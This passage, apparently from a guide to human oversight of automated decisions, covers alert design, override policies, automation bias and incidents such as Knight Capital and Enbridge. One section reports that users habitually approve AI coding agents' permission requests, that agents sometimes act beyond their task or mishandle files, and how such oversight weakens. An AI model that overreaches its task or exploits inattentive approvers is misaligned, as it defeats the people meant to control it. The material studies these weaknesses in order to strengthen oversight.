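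It must also be clear what the confidence percentage refers to. The detector may report 95% confidence that the compressors have stopped, but its recommendation of freezer 1,141 could still be wrong because that freezer might be full. Showing one percentage beside both statements would make the recommendation look as well founded as the diagnosis.

An explanation can make bad advice more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested two kinds of explanation with people making tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning made participants more likely to be wrong too, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, even expert dermatologists gained no more from advice with explanations than from advice alone.

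A useful explanation includes evidence the manager can check. For example, someone standing next to the freezer can test "Both compressors have drawn no current since 1:30" in a few seconds, while "The pattern is consistent with compressor failure" only restates the conclusion.

### Which version to send

An experienced manager with 110 minutes to decide should usually get the condition message, because the manager has time to think and probably has more information about the store than the system does. If the system predicts that the food will thaw soon and the manager has only five minutes to decide, the named action is better, provided that it is usually right. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a cockpit alert that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision.

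A new manager is a harder case. Novices gain least from a flag, so they need the named action more, but they are also less able to recognise a bad one. If the system's recommendations are reliable, the chain can send the new manager a simple plan along with the evidence:

> Freezer 1,140 is at −13 °C and warming. The door is shut, and both compressors have drawn no current since 1:30. The stock will start to thaw at about 5:00. The suggested action is to move what fits into freezer 1,141, starting before 4:00. Nine of the last ten suggestions like this were right. The first things to check are whether freezer 1,140 is plugged in and whether freezer 1,141 has room.

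The chain could instead show managers the suggestion only when they press a button. Results from chess clubs are a reason not to do this with staff who are still learning. In the 12-week experiment in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students who got only alerts improved by 64%, while those who also had a button that revealed the best move improved by 30%.

If the recommendations are unreliable and the manager is new, neither version is good enough. The system should instead send the condition message to an experienced manager at another store, who can phone the new manager and talk through what to do.

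## Handling overrides

Even a well-presented recommendation is sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it may know why. Suppose the grocery chain also uses software to order stock, and it recommends 40 bags of ice for a Saturday. The store manager orders 200 because a street festival will pass the store. The manager has private information, meaning facts the system can't access. Conditions can also change faster than the data, such as when a rival shop across the road closes on Thursday. Or the system may be faulty, such as when a stuck sensor makes it recommend emptying a working freezer.

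In each of these cases, the override adds something the system missed. But a manager might also order 200 bags of ice because the store ran out two summers ago, and that override looks the same on the ordering screen.

### Why else people override

Distrust is one reason. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people often won't use algorithms that forecast better than humans do, especially after learning that the algorithms make mistakes. People were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven studies with consumers and traced part of the distrust to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. So if the freezer chain fixes a software fault, it should tell the managers who saw it.

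Managers can keep to old habits after a new system is introduced, even when their pay rewards them for following it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommends clearance prices at Zara, the Spanish clothing retailer. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers who set prices for each country earned more when revenue rose, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%.

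Before they had the software, managers cut prices whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, which clears the stock but doesn't always bring in the most money. Their overrides still reflected this habit. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock would last made a manager about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

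Workload also affects overrides, but not always in the same direction. With each additional group of products to price, managers in countries where Zara runs its own stores became 2.6 points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong, describes a field experiment with workers who stock drinks machines in Japan. They had an incentive to increase sales but were unwilling to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to offer. The main reason they gave was the extra work.

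People also react to things that don't predict demand. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism among the reasons planners adjust forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

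### What field experiments have found

A better forecast doesn't always mean more profit. Managers also choose which recommendations to override, and if they mostly override those for unusual products, comparing these products with the rest will be misleading. Several companies have therefore chosen at random which overrides to carry out and which to ignore.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). During the 12-month trial, which covered more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them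 in others chosen at random.

Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The average was negative because most of the parts were in the mature or declining stage of their sales.

The retailer's buyers had information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can therefore see which parts are failing before independent retailers have any sales history, and the buyers talk to manufacturers all the time.

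Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants at a spare-parts chain raised profit by an average of 4.92%, compared with automation alone, by changing the demand forecast used by the inventory algorithm. Correcting a forecast may suit people better than correcting the final decision, since a merchant who expects demand to rise doesn't have to work out how much stock each store needs. But neither experiment compared the two approaches directly, so other differences could explain the results.

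Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix also explains why private information isn't enough. Let ε be the algorithm's forecast error and η the merchant's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Adjustments add their own variance, var(η), so they reduce the total only if they offset enough of the algorithm's errors, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½ var(η). In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 of variance and the covariance was −2,065, so the total fell by about 1,768. If the covariance had been half as strong, the total would have risen by about 296, even though the merchants would still have had useful knowledge.

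### Zalando's two experiments

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested what happens when it blocks overrides. Its pricing algorithm sets prices that take effect unless someone intervenes. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) explains that category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can propose a bigger discount but can't raise a price. A pricing manager then approves or rejects the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discount. These interventions affected about 7% of daily prices.

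Before the first experiment, the researchers used Zalando's forecasts to rank the proposed overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. They took the worse half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides for a randomly chosen part of this sample. It did not tell the category managers, so that they would not change their behaviour.

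The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had made an override.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the worse half by prediction | −60% | +237% |
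| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment: the better half by prediction | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment: the worse half by prediction | −21% | +11% (not statistically significant) |

The 237% is so large partly because the managers' discounts had left little profit to begin with. In the second experiment, the changes in revenue and profit across Zalando's whole range were too small to distinguish from zero. Both experiments were too short to show what the unsold clothes would cost Zalando later in the season.

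One weakness of the managers' discounts was that they applied in every country, whereas the algorithm set a separate price for each. Zalando limits how far its algorithm may discount a product and how much it may change a price each week. Huelden and colleagues believe that managers' overrides worked well when they went beyond these limits and the forecasts supported doing so. If they are right, the managers helped partly because they had the authority to take risks that the algorithm was not allowed to take.

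A Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines tried limiting the number of overrides instead of judging each one. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the restocking algorithm, another could override it freely, and the third could reduce the recommended quantity of at most two products per machine.

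Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose better products to override. So although downward adjustments usually improve forecasts, workers made too many of them without a limit. The gains from the limit were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives and, as at the car-parts retailer, products in their growth stage.

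People may have more to add when the algorithm is simple. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) studied a chain whose system recommended orders based on a moving average of past sales. The system improved service levels by 2.9% without extra inventory and cut the time managers spent on ordering by 36.5%. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities because they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. The study compared stores with and without the system, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the overrides.

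### Measuring what overrides are worth

Many companies track the share of recommendations that staff override. A rate of zero is a warning sign, but any other rate doesn't show whether staff overrode the right recommendations. Suppose two managers each receive 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and each overrides ten, for an override rate of 10%. The first manager overrides the ten wrong ones and ends up with no errors. The second picks ten at random and, on average, corrects one error and replaces nine good recommendations with bad decisions, which leaves 18 errors.

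In an example from Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, merchants changed the forecasts for 81.6% of established products in the higher-earning half and 79.1% in the lower-earning half. The changes raised profit in the higher-earning half but made no measurable difference in the lower-earning half. Across all products, the top fifth by earnings accounted for 97% of the total gain, so the merchants could have skipped most of their overrides with little loss of profit.

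To measure quality, a company can run a small version of Zalando's experiments. Suppose managers at an online shop propose 200 overrides. The shop uses its forecasts to label 100 of them good and 100 poor. It then blocks a random half of each group and compares the profit on products whose overrides were blocked with the profit on those whose overrides were allowed.

Products earned €3 more on average when the shop allowed an override than when it blocked one. That average combines a gain of €11 where the forecast was good and a loss of €5 where it was poor. Applying these results to all 200 proposals gives the following totals.

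| Policy | Extra profit compared with no overrides |
|---|---|
| Block every override | €0 |
| Allow every override | 200 × €3 = €600 |
| Allow only those with a good forecast | 100 × €11 = €1,100 |

A shop that looked only at the average would keep every override and miss out on another €500. If the average had been −€3, it might have abolished all overrides, including the good ones.

200 proposals would probably be too few. If profit per product has a standard deviation of €40, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about €5.70. The true average effect could then plausibly lie between −€8 and €14. To reduce the standard error to €1, the shop would need 3,200 products in each group. It should also put close substitutes in the same group, as Zalando did, because a discount on one pair of boots takes sales from similar pairs.

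Random blocking is unsuitable where a wrong decision could hurt someone. The freezer chain can't ignore a manager's warning that food has thawed just to find out whether the manager was right, but it can check each override against what the technician finds the next day.

### Limits, reasons and feedback

The first thing to settle is who may override what. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car-parts retailer where only a handful of managers may override the software's stocking recommendations for thousands of stores. This makes sense if the relevant knowledge comes from talking to suppliers. At the grocery chain, most of it comes from being in the store, so the rights belong there. The chain might set them out like this:

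| System's proposal or action | Who may override it | Limit | What the chain checks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stock | Night manager | None | The technician's finding and the state of the food |
| Discard the stock | Night manager, who may keep the food but not sell it | Only the food safety manager can return it to sale | The food's temperature record |
| Start the backup compressor | Night manager or technician | Lapses after 24 hours unless someone renews it | Whether the compressor was safe to run |
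| Order 40 bags of ice | Store manager | Two reductions per delivery; increases up to the space available | Bags sold, and when the ice ran out |

The limits on overrides depend on the harm a bad override could do. Refusing to discard food is harmless as long as nobody sells it. An override of the automatic compressor start needs an end date, because a manager who switches it off during a repair may forget to switch it back on.

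A limit on numbers, like the two reductions per delivery, also changes when people use their overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a person who can make only a fixed number of overrides over a series of decisions. Let V(τ, k) be the best total result the person can expect with τ decisions and k overrides left. Using an override now is worthwhile if the gain is at least

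V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

A manager with a limited number of overrides should use one only when the gain is at least the value of keeping it for the remaining decisions. Suppose a manager has two decisions and one override left. If half of all decisions offer nothing to gain and the other half offer €20 on average, saving the override for the last decision is worth €10, so the manager should use it now only for a gain of €10 or more. It is better to save overrides when a few cases offer very large gains, and to use them early when the gains are all similar.

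Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers' overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could have produced the same pattern. Still, if a grocery chain gave managers a monthly allowance of overrides, they might use it up before a heatwave. Renewing the allowance with each delivery would avoid this problem.

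*Against your better judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments, assessing their results and requiring managers to justify them in writing, according to its abstract. A useful justification contains a fact that someone can check, such as "street festival on Saturday" rather than "expecting a busy weekend". The American Accounting Association's summary of *The Folly of Forecasting* reports that a manufacturer's sales forecasts became more accurate when forecasters had to break them down by source of demand. This also reduced some employees' tendency to inflate forecasts for their own benefit.

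The chain's log could offer four reasons for an override: private information, changed conditions, faulty data, and personal preference. Including personal preference gives managers an honest option when they have no better reason. The log should also store the original recommendation and what the manager did instead. But filling in the log takes effort, which can push tired managers towards accepting bad advice, much as a pre-ticked option does. A manager who gets an alert at 2:10 a.m. should be able to act first and give the reason in the morning.

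The person then needs to see the outcome in a form they can interpret. In 2011, Zara began showing its managers how much clearance revenue they had earned relative to the full-price value of their initial stock, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. In 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries. It rose by 15.3 points among those who had followed the advice least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Zara changed everyone's screen at the same time, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's. Higher adherence also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, although revenue improved over the period.

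For the ice order, the manager might see "You ordered 200 and sold 180; the system recommended 40." Orders below the recommendation are harder to judge. If a manager cuts an order from 40 bags to 20 and sells all 20, the chain can't tell from sales alone whether customers wanted 21 bags or 60. Recording when the ice ran out gives the chain some idea of demand.

A manager who overrides a price also changes the sales data that the algorithm uses for its next recommendation, according to *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) by the consulting firm CRA. It summarises research in which early overrides were valuable because they improved what the algorithm learned, while later ones were most valuable when they corrected its errors. Managers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone only if the managers' judgement was different enough for the algorithm to learn from, without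 being too biased.

The ordering software therefore needs a record of the festival, or it may treat 180 bags as normal Saturday demand. It also shouldn't learn to copy every override, because many are mistakes. If several managers report the same faulty sensor or missing event, the chain should correct the data so that nobody has to make that override again.

### When blocking turns advice into a rule

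A company that says its staff have the final decision can't also let software refuse their overrides, even if it can predict which ones will lose money. Carrying out those overrides seems wasteful. How much staff authority conflicts with avoiding the losses depends on what the company does with doubtful overrides.

| Response to a doubtful override | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The software shows its forecast, then carries out the override | The manager |
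| The software holds the override until a second person agrees | The second person |
| The software refuses, but the manager can appeal | Whoever hears the appeal, if they answer in time |
| The software refuses and allows no appeal | The people who set the blocking rule |

A recommendation becomes a rule when the manager can no longer get a different action carried out in time. If stock has to move within an hour, an appeal that takes two hours has the same effect as a refusal. In a purely advisory system, the software can't block anything because managers move the food themselves. At Zalando, the algorithm sets the price, so a category manager's only authority over it is the override. For the 15 days of the first experiment, managers whose proposals Zalando blocked did not know that they had lost this authority. Secrecy was reasonable in a short test, but permanent secrecy would leave managers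 believing that they had corrected prices when they had not.

Carrying out every override is also a weak safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research suggests people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and that policies create a false sense of security when they assume people can. This weakens the case for unlimited overrides, but it doesn't mean the algorithm should judge them.

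The main danger of selective blocking is that the forecast used to judge an override may rely on the same incomplete or faulty data that made the override necessary. Without data on the festival, the software would predict that most of the 200 bags will go unsold, and would block the order. If a stuck sensor led to the original recommendation, a forecast based on that sensor will also support it. Zalando's results show that its forecasts could separate better overrides from worse ones on average, but a few overrides that the forecasts rate poorly could still be very valuable. The results from the car-parts retailer suggest that these are likely to involve new products, which have no sales history.

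Selective blocking therefore suits decisions that are frequent, reversible and involve little money, but only after a random test has shown that the forecasts work. The company should tell staff about the block, exempt new products and reports of faulty data, and keep letting some doubtful overrides through to check that the forecasts are still right. In the invented test, allowing ten of the 100 poor overrides would cost about €50. For most other decisions, showing the manager the forecast is enough. A cap like the vending company's falls between blocking overrides and showing a forecast, because workers still choose which overrides to make but cannot make a third reduction on a machine, however good the reason.

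People can also keep authority over the goal while giving up most individual decisions. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a newer Zalando tool for sales campaigns. For each product, it chooses the discount that maximises

long-term profit + α × revenue during the sale

Staff choose α. A higher value means deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less profit later. The tool shows them the predicted results for several values, and they can still intervene by hand in an emergency such as a pandemic. In 23 tests across 12 markets, the tool earned about 6% more profit than the previous mixture of manual and algorithmic pricing, with similar sales and revenue. It also had new daily forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making fewer manual decisions.

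The freezer chain could block some changes to ice orders on these terms. It should not block a manager who refuses to discard food or who stops a compressor that smells of burning. The manager can see and smell things that the sensors don't measure, and an unnecessary stop does far less harm than a fire.

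## How reliance on alerts leads to failures

Months of mostly correct alerts weaken a manager's habit of walking past the equipment, so the manager may not be there to smell a compressor burning and stop it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Complacency, a related term, means watching a system too little because it has usually worked. People buy fault detectors so they don't have to check every freezer by hand, so both tendencies are partly reasonable and therefore hard to train away.

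### Silence taken as safety

Someone who misses a problem because the system raised no alert has made an omission error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students respond to events on a set of gauges during a simple simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that announced the events. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it.

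In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer, manage fuel and monitor an automatic system that dealt with engine faults, all at the same time. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people noticed 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they noticed 82%. People whose only job was to monitor the system noticed nearly all of them. A night manager always has other jobs, so a reminder to check freezers that haven't triggered an alert will probably achieve little.

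At the freezer chain, the sign of this failure is that shoppers and cleaners report warm freezers before the system or the staff do. Random inspections can also reveal it, but they find rare faults slowly. At the higher of the chain's two thresholds, two of the 1,982 unflagged freezers have a developing fault, so a planner who inspected 20 unflagged freezers a day would find one about every 50 days. Even if the detector had stopped working and flagged nothing, inspections would find only one fault every ten days. An employee can test the system faster by warming a sensor by hand and waiting for the alert. If none arrives, the chain knows the same day that a lack of alerts from that freezer is not evidence that it is working.

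### Wrong advice followed

A commission error is following a wrong alert or recommendation despite available evidence against it. In the flight experiment, the aid sometimes recommended a step that the gauges contradicted, and the students took that step about 65% of the time.

Experts also follow wrong suggestions from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. Training in AI literacy does not seem to be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical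 diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had this training.

In both experiments, people had the contrary evidence available and did not use it. Making evidence available is therefore a weaker remedy than requiring people to use it. For example, the freezer chain can require managers to take the food's temperature with a hand-held thermometer and enter it on a form before they discard the food. The records will then also show errors, such as food discarded with no temperature entered or a technician sent out to a compressor that was running.

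### Approval by habit

AI agents that write code often ask the user's permission before they run a command, so their makers can see how people handle approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

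The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through a separate model that automatically blocks risky actions, and it stopped 89% of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

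A person working behind the automatic check would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. People did better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the agent's task, which is a poor record for a last line of defence.

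The habit also builds up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers' individual approval rates rose on average, and the overall rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Over the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects went down.

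The agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues could not rule that out because they had no measure of code quality. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also began to comment less. Reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents might also comment less, so this evidence is at most suggestive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's agent turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking each step in order to monitor the task as a whole. However, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

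Approval requests themselves contribute to these failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

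The best-supported remedy is to ask people less often and about larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% fall in requests when the agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which it can't affect anything else. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. Letting people write their own permission rules in advance looks less promising. Among the first 94 participants in the overreach experiment, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action.

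At the freezer chain, approval times would show whether managers were approving discards out of habit. A manager who takes four seconds to approve every discard request, whether it covers one freezer or twelve, is not reading the requests.

### Alerts that everyone receives and nobody owns

Sending an alert to more people can make a response less likely. If ten people receive an alert and each has a 30% chance of acting on it, somebody will act 97% of the time. But if seeing nine other names on the list reduces each person's chance to 2%, somebody will act only 18% of the time.

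Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on a morning that began with such messages. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, Power Peg no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it would keep sending more.

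Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to trade. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

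Senior staff noticed the positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the problem on the live system by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

Software recorded the error 89 minutes before trading began, so the data was collected in time. The failure before the opening came after that step, because nothing marked the emails as urgent or sent them to a person whose job was to deal with them. Clearer ownership would have been enough at that stage, since an engineer responsible for router errors would have had that time to respond. The SEC concluded that including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

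After 9:30, the failure was in choosing and carrying out an action. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Clear authority to shut the system down would have helped, but the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, so even a five-minute discussion would have cost about $50 million. This stage called for more automation, such as a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or one that stopped trading at a preset limit.

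The freezer chain's equivalent is an email list called "all managers". Each alert should go to one named person, and to a second person if the first has not acknowledged it within ten minutes.

### Real alerts explained away

People who read an alert can still convince themselves that it is harmless. Most alerts do have a harmless cause, and each time the harmless explanation is right, it comes to mind more easily.

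On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the next 17 hours shift by shift. Three alarms appeared almost at once in the control room in Edmonton. A few minutes later, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it raised a leak alarm. The analyst in charge of that software attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a partly filled pipe, which can trigger the same alarm. The alarm then cleared, as leak alarms did whenever the oil stopped moving, and the operators stopped worrying.

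The explanation was believable because the line had had three column separations in the previous twelve months, according to InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarms came back within minutes. Enbridge required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than ten minutes, but a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed longer, and the pumps ran for an hour. They were sending in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking." At 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, and the analyst called the alarm "false." They restarted the line at 7:20 and pumped for another half hour. Afterwards the operator said that something about it felt wrong.

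During the third shift, a regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, and he agreed to another start. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a worker from a gas company called the control room to report oil in a creek, and staff began closing the valves within a minute. By then about 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it pumped into the broken line during the two restarts.

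The sensors and software worked in this case, but the analysis failed once people took it over. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline climbs or drops, and the ground around Marshall is nearly flat. Old records also showed that leak alarms on this line were rare. Nobody checked either fact before accepting column separation as the explanation, and the team then chose what to do based on that diagnosis. Operators had the authority to stop the line without asking anyone, but the NTSB found that the analyst was leading the team in practice and that the supervisor, who was supposed to lead, deferred to him.

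Clearer authority would have helped, whereas more alarms would have added nothing. The most important change would have been a rule that the person who proposes the harmless explanation can't also approve the restart. A little automation could have supported that rule. If the pumps had shut off automatically ten minutes after the first leak alarm of each restart, they would have run for about 45 minutes in total instead of 90, and the staff could have kept arguing with the line shut.

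The staff also asked whether a leak was the most likely explanation, when they should have compared the expected costs of restarting and staying shut. Suppose a needless delay costs $1 million and restarting a broken pipeline costs $500 million. Staying shut is then cheaper on average if the chance of a rupture is above 0.2%. With those figures, an operator who was 99% sure of column separation should still have sent somebody to check for a leak.

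The freezer chain can apply the same reasoning to alerts that managers close as harmless. A manager who writes "probably a defrost" should also have to record an observation that would have been different if the fault were real, such as that the compressor was running. If a freezer's alerts get the same harmless explanation three times in one night, the fourth alert should go to someone else.

### Skills lost through disuse

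A manager who always receives a finished diagnosis may forget how to diagnose problems. The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the search.

Sánchez reviews a Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using AI routinely. Doctors found adenomas, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a reason to investigate, not as an established effect.

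A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
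|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors had returned to about their starting level (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one. It is consistent with a smaller loss, such as a fall from 28% to 24%.

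AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software did better work later, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

This evidence does not settle whether relying on alerts erodes skill. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole picture, and so practises the skill during every procedure. A night manager who gets a brief naming the tripped breaker no longer does any of the diagnosis. The manager's situation is closer to the laboratory experiments on automation breakdowns, in which people who had stopped choosing actions did worse when they had to take over. If managers do lose skill, the chain will see it on the nights when the system is down.

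### The same error at every site

Suppose 100 stores each have their own technician, and each technician independently misjudges a fault on 1% of nights. On an average night one store gets it wrong, and ten stores almost never do so together. Now suppose all 100 stores use one model, and on 1% of nights, conditions that affect every store cause it to misjudge faults at all of them. The average number of errors is the same, but three or four nights a year all 100 stores are wrong at once. The chain has enough electricians to deal with an error at one store, but not at 100. A manager who doubts the diagnosis also can't learn much by phoning another store, because it uses the same model.

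A shared error can go unnoticed for a long time because no single site sees enough cases to reveal it. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Day-to-day use had not exposed the problem because a doctor can spot an absurd prediction, but can't tell that the predictions are generally poor without pooled results from many patients.

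The freezer chain should therefore collect outcomes from all its stores in one place, and try each update in 20 stores before the rest. It should also keep a different system running alongside, such as the temperature alarm in each freezer's own controller, because differences between systems can keep a fault from spreading. At Knight Capital, the fault stayed on one server as long as the other seven ran different code, and it spread when the firm tried to make all eight the same.

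### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect several of these failures, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Useful oversight of an AI agent requires attention, knowledge of the work, and an understanding of what the agent is doing and why. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so the overseer falls back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever is fluently written. The overseer also does less of the underlying work and loses skill at it. The cases that most need a person are rare and difficult, so the overseer is by then least prepared for them. The paper takes this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983.

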